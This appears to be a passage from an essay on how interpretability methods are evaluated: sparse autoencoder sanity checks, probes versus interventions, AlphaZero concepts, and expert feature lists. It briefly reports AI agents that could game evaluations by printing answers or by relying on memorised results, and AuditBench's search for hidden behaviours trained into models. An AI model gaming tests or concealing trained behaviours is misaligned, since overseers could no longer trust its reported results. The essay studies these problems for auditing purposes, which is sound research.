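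Random networks did much worse on board positions than on these descriptions. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because words for particular concepts are rare in text and so easy for a sparse autoencoder to find, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. Another likely reason is that a network has to compute the position from the moves, whereas the word "papers" is already in the input. Comparing a trained network with a random one is therefore most useful for properties that take some computation. The comparison can show that training changed the score, but not that the trained network uses the property.

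### Searching thousands of units for a match

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each unit is active, and its decoder gives each unit a direction in the space of activations. The group fixed one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, the decoder's directions could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These are the results for one design on the language model Gemma-2-2B:

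| Measure | Fully trained | Directions near random | Directions random | Encoder random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Recognising a concept from one unit | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of an autoencoder's units scored 0.90 when the autoencoder was fully trained and 0.88 when the units' directions were near random. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures don't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

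The milder version is less random than it sounds, though, because training can still move each unit a long way towards something meaningful. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and in a space that large nearly every meaningful direction is almost at right angles to a random one. With completely random directions, the score for editing facts fell to 0.55. Across 30 comparisons, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better at editing in 20 and at recognising concepts in 21. Training does improve these scores, but 0.72 for recognising concepts is much less impressive when random directions score 0.69 and guessing scores 0.50.

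This is partly because the test picks the best of the autoencoder's 73,728 units. Suppose each unit is active on a random half of all texts, and we label 20 texts positive or negative by tossing a coin. The best unit will probably agree with at least 19 of the 20 labels. With 1,000 texts, the best unit would agree with only about 57% of the labels. In both cases, the chosen unit would do no better than chance on new texts.

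Shuffling the labels measures this effect directly. If the score stays high when the labels are random, the search can fit arbitrary labels. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a similar control for probes, in which each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. A probe that does well on these labels is good at memorising, so its success on real labels is weaker evidence about the network.

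Shuffling the labels wouldn't have exposed the problem that Heap and colleagues found. The word "papers" appears in some texts and not in others, and a random network preserves this difference. Shuffling breaks the link between text and label, so the score would fall even though the network had learned nothing.

### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe examines a network only up to the layer where the probe reads the activations. Two networks with identical layers up to that point would get the same probe score, even if only one of them used the probed property in its later layers. To tell them apart, we have to change the activations and see what the rest of the network does. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later part of the network uses.

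Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested the difference on a network that counts objects in simple pictures. The network divides each picture into patches and adds a token, called CLS, which collects information from the patches and gives the answer. After training, it counted 1 to 10 objects without error.

In one test, the first picture contained a square and a rectangle, and the second contained only the square. The researchers ran the network on both pictures and copied the activations for the square from the first run into the second. When they did this in the middle layers, the network's answer changed from 1 to 2, even though the square looks the same in both pictures. The activations for the square evidently contained information about the other object, although a linear probe couldn't recover the count from them accurately.

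The reverse was true in the final layers, where the probe recovered the count from the object patches more than 90% of the time, but swapping those patches had no effect on the answer. The CLS token also showed a mismatch, because the count was readable there from the middle layers on but affected the answer only in the final layers. The researchers found the same pattern in 20 pairs of pictures.

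If "number of objects" were on a feature map and we graded explanations by decoding, an explanation that pointed to the object patches in the final layers would get a high score. But it would be wrong about where the network gets its answer, because the CLS token has apparently already collected the count by then.

An intervention doesn't prove that the activations contain an accurate version of the property, either. In a picture with three objects, restoring the patch for one of them in the middle layers raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3, so the patches influenced the count without containing the exact number.

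Language models show a similar gap. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe that reads from Gemma-2-9B's activations whether a statement is true. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to list the features that the probe relied on most and the features that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". About 12% of the features were on both lists. Deleting features on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Deleting features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%.

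The difference arises partly because the researchers chose the shared features for their effect on the output. It was smaller when they selected features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, where the shared features changed 12% of answers and the probe's own features changed 8.5%. The probe's features had some effect on the model's answers, but their importance to the probe poorly predicted their importance to the model.

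Interventions are the right control for testing whether a model uses a property, as long as the intervention method is simple. A flexible alignment map can create a connection that the network doesn't have, as happened with addition's carry variable.

### Concepts that no expert listed

An explanation gets no credit for identifying a concept that isn't on the list, as with the missing fire extinguisher. AlphaZero is a good place to look for such concepts because it learned chess only by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human.

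Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for them without a list. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations and prefers one. The researchers assumed that some concept explains the preference, and that it corresponds to a direction v in the network's activations. In the simplest case, they looked for the v that minimises

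‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ are the activations along the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ those along a rejected one. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

Most of the resulting directions were of little use, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions involving it. They trained this version on some of these positions and tested whether it found AlphaZero's move in others. As a baseline, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

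The second filter was for novelty. The researchers collected 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's games, and computed the main directions in the network's activations for each set. A concept's novelty is

(error when rebuilding v from the human directions) − (error when rebuilding v from AlphaZero's directions).

They kept a concept only if this value was positive for every number of directions they used, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 in 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

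Four leading grandmasters, among them the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. They first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
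| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. The second set of puzzles could also have been easier. No group of players saw random AlphaZero games for comparison, so the players may just have got better at guessing which moves AlphaZero tends to play. The researchers did make a similar comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from positions chosen for a concept than from random ones.

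In a puzzle illustrating one of the concepts, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small pawn move by its opponent, which makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster who studied the puzzle had preferred a natural developing move, and called AlphaZero's idea "clever". When the researchers compared this concept with ones that already had names, its strongest links were to gaining space and recapturing pieces. An explanation of the concept might get a partial score on a feature map with those two entries, but the map would leave out the plan that connects them.

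No control can identify everything missing from a list of features. Teaching avoids this problem because, like other simulatability tests, it doesn't require anyone to name what the learner learned. It still needs the same kind of baseline.

### Lists that favour a method or an accepted view

Experts may also have listed something false. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that experiments on parts of a language model and describes what each part does. They graded it on six published circuit analyses, using another language model to judge whether the agent's descriptions matched the human researchers'.

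The agent disagreed with the published description of one attention head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head". Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. The agent may have lost marks for describing the head better than the experts did. It could also gain marks without doing any research, because the model behind it, Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to have memorised at least one of the published analyses.

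A second list, written by other experts who haven't seen the first, would show how much the ranking of explanations depends on who wrote the list. Schut and colleagues cite earlier work in which different sets of examples for human concepts led to inconsistent conclusions, which is some reason to expect the rankings to differ. Agreement between the lists would be only weak evidence that they are right, because both groups of experts could have learned the same mistaken theory.

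Two lists can also give a feature different labels but the same score. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose the masculine form in Spanish. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, a list with "doctor" and a list with "male" will both fit the neuron perfectly. The first suggests that the model is biased, but the second doesn't. Deciding between them requires sentences about men who aren't doctors or doctors who aren't men.

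Researchers can also fit their method to the test, even unintentionally, if they keep adjusting it until the score improves. They can avoid this by holding back some features or questions until the end. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents repeatedly redesign a statistical model so that it predicted well and GPT-4o could answer questions about it from its printed description. An agent could have cheated by printing the answers, so the researchers told the agents not to and kept 157 of the 200 tests hidden from them.

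On the hidden tests, GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly for one of the redesigned models. It answered 17% correctly for the most accurate standard model, which predicted only slightly better than the redesigned one. It answered 69% correctly for plain linear regression, which predicted much worse. The agents therefore hadn't just learned to answer the 43 tests they could see. However, the researchers had split a single list of tests at random, so the hidden tests share any gaps in the visible ones.

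### Whether good scores predict usefulness

If a score measures something real about an explanation, explanations with higher scores should usually be more useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this with 90 sparse autoencoders. For each one, they compared how well a language model could describe its units and how well turning those units up steered the network.

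The researchers measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Overall, τ was 0.30, which means the autoencoder with better descriptions was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. Among the sparsest autoencoders τ was 0.54, but among some of the denser ones it was slightly negative. When they used only the units that had the largest effects on the network's output, the relationship disappeared.

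This study tested automatic descriptions rather than a list written by experts, but the reason for the weak result probably applies to both. A description scores well if it predicts when a unit is active (decoding), while steering depends on what happens when someone changes the unit (intervention).

Singh and colleagues reported the most favourable result from 2026. They gave their redesigned models to four AI agents that analyse data, and tested the agents on 13 datasets with questions that human experts had already answered. The agents scored between 8% and 73% higher than with standard tools. Here the test was close to the intended use, since both required a language model to read a printed statistical model and draw conclusions from it. But GPT-4o both took the original tests and graded the final analyses, so some of the improvement may reflect what GPT-4o can read easily. The redesigned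 models were also often more accurate than the standard ones, which could have helped the agents regardless of readability.

*AuditBench* (2026) shows that a good explanation can still fail to help. It tests whether AI agents can discover hidden behaviours that researchers have trained into language models. One tool, which has the model continue pieces of text, reliably reveals some of these behaviours when a program runs it. When an agent had to decide how to use the tool, it found them in only about 15% of attempts. In two-thirds of the attempts that offered the tool, the agent never used it. On one group of models, two other tools lowered the agent's success rate by 5 and 11 percentage points, because it relied on them instead of exploring. Scoring only a tool's output would not detect these failures.

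### When a test with known answers is good enough

People who defend hand-chosen features can accept all of this and still prefer them to the alternatives. Every feature map leaves something out, but we know the right answers for what it includes. A general criterion doesn't give us known right answers if its reference class or alignment map is undefined.

The best argument for this view is that tests with known answers catch failures that other measures miss. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and tested four designs of sparse autoencoder on them. When all features were equally common, three of the designs reconstructed about two-thirds of the variance but found almost none of the features, and one of them found only 3. Without the known answers, these three would have looked reasonably successful. The fourth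 design, TopK, found 99.9% of the features.

Passing such a test is only weak evidence that a method will work on a real model. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, TopK found only 43%. Its advantage also disappeared on Gemma, where versions with random parts again came close to the fully trained one. Failing the test is still good evidence against a method, because the test is easy and its answers are known.

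The same problem affects tests that use planted behaviours. Tools that describe activations can help find planted behaviours, but they didn't help when Karvonen and colleagues tried the tools on natural behaviour. They also warn that results can vary considerably with how researchers trained the behaviour into the model.

The defence is strongest when someone asks about a particular feature on the list. A regulator who asks whether a bank's model uses an applicant's sex needs to be able to test the model with that one input changed, but doesn't need a complete list of the model's concepts. The defence is weakest when nobody knows what might be wrong with the model, because the flaw may involve a feature that isn't on the list.

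Designers can also build the list of features into the model. Lee and colleagues describe models that first predict concepts chosen by experts and then base their output on those concepts. In one study of knee X-rays, arthritis predictions improved significantly when experts corrected the predicted concepts. Checking the listed features is much more informative for these models because they have to use those features to reach their answers. But the experts' concepts are hard to transfer to other tasks, and sometimes even to another dataset for the same task.
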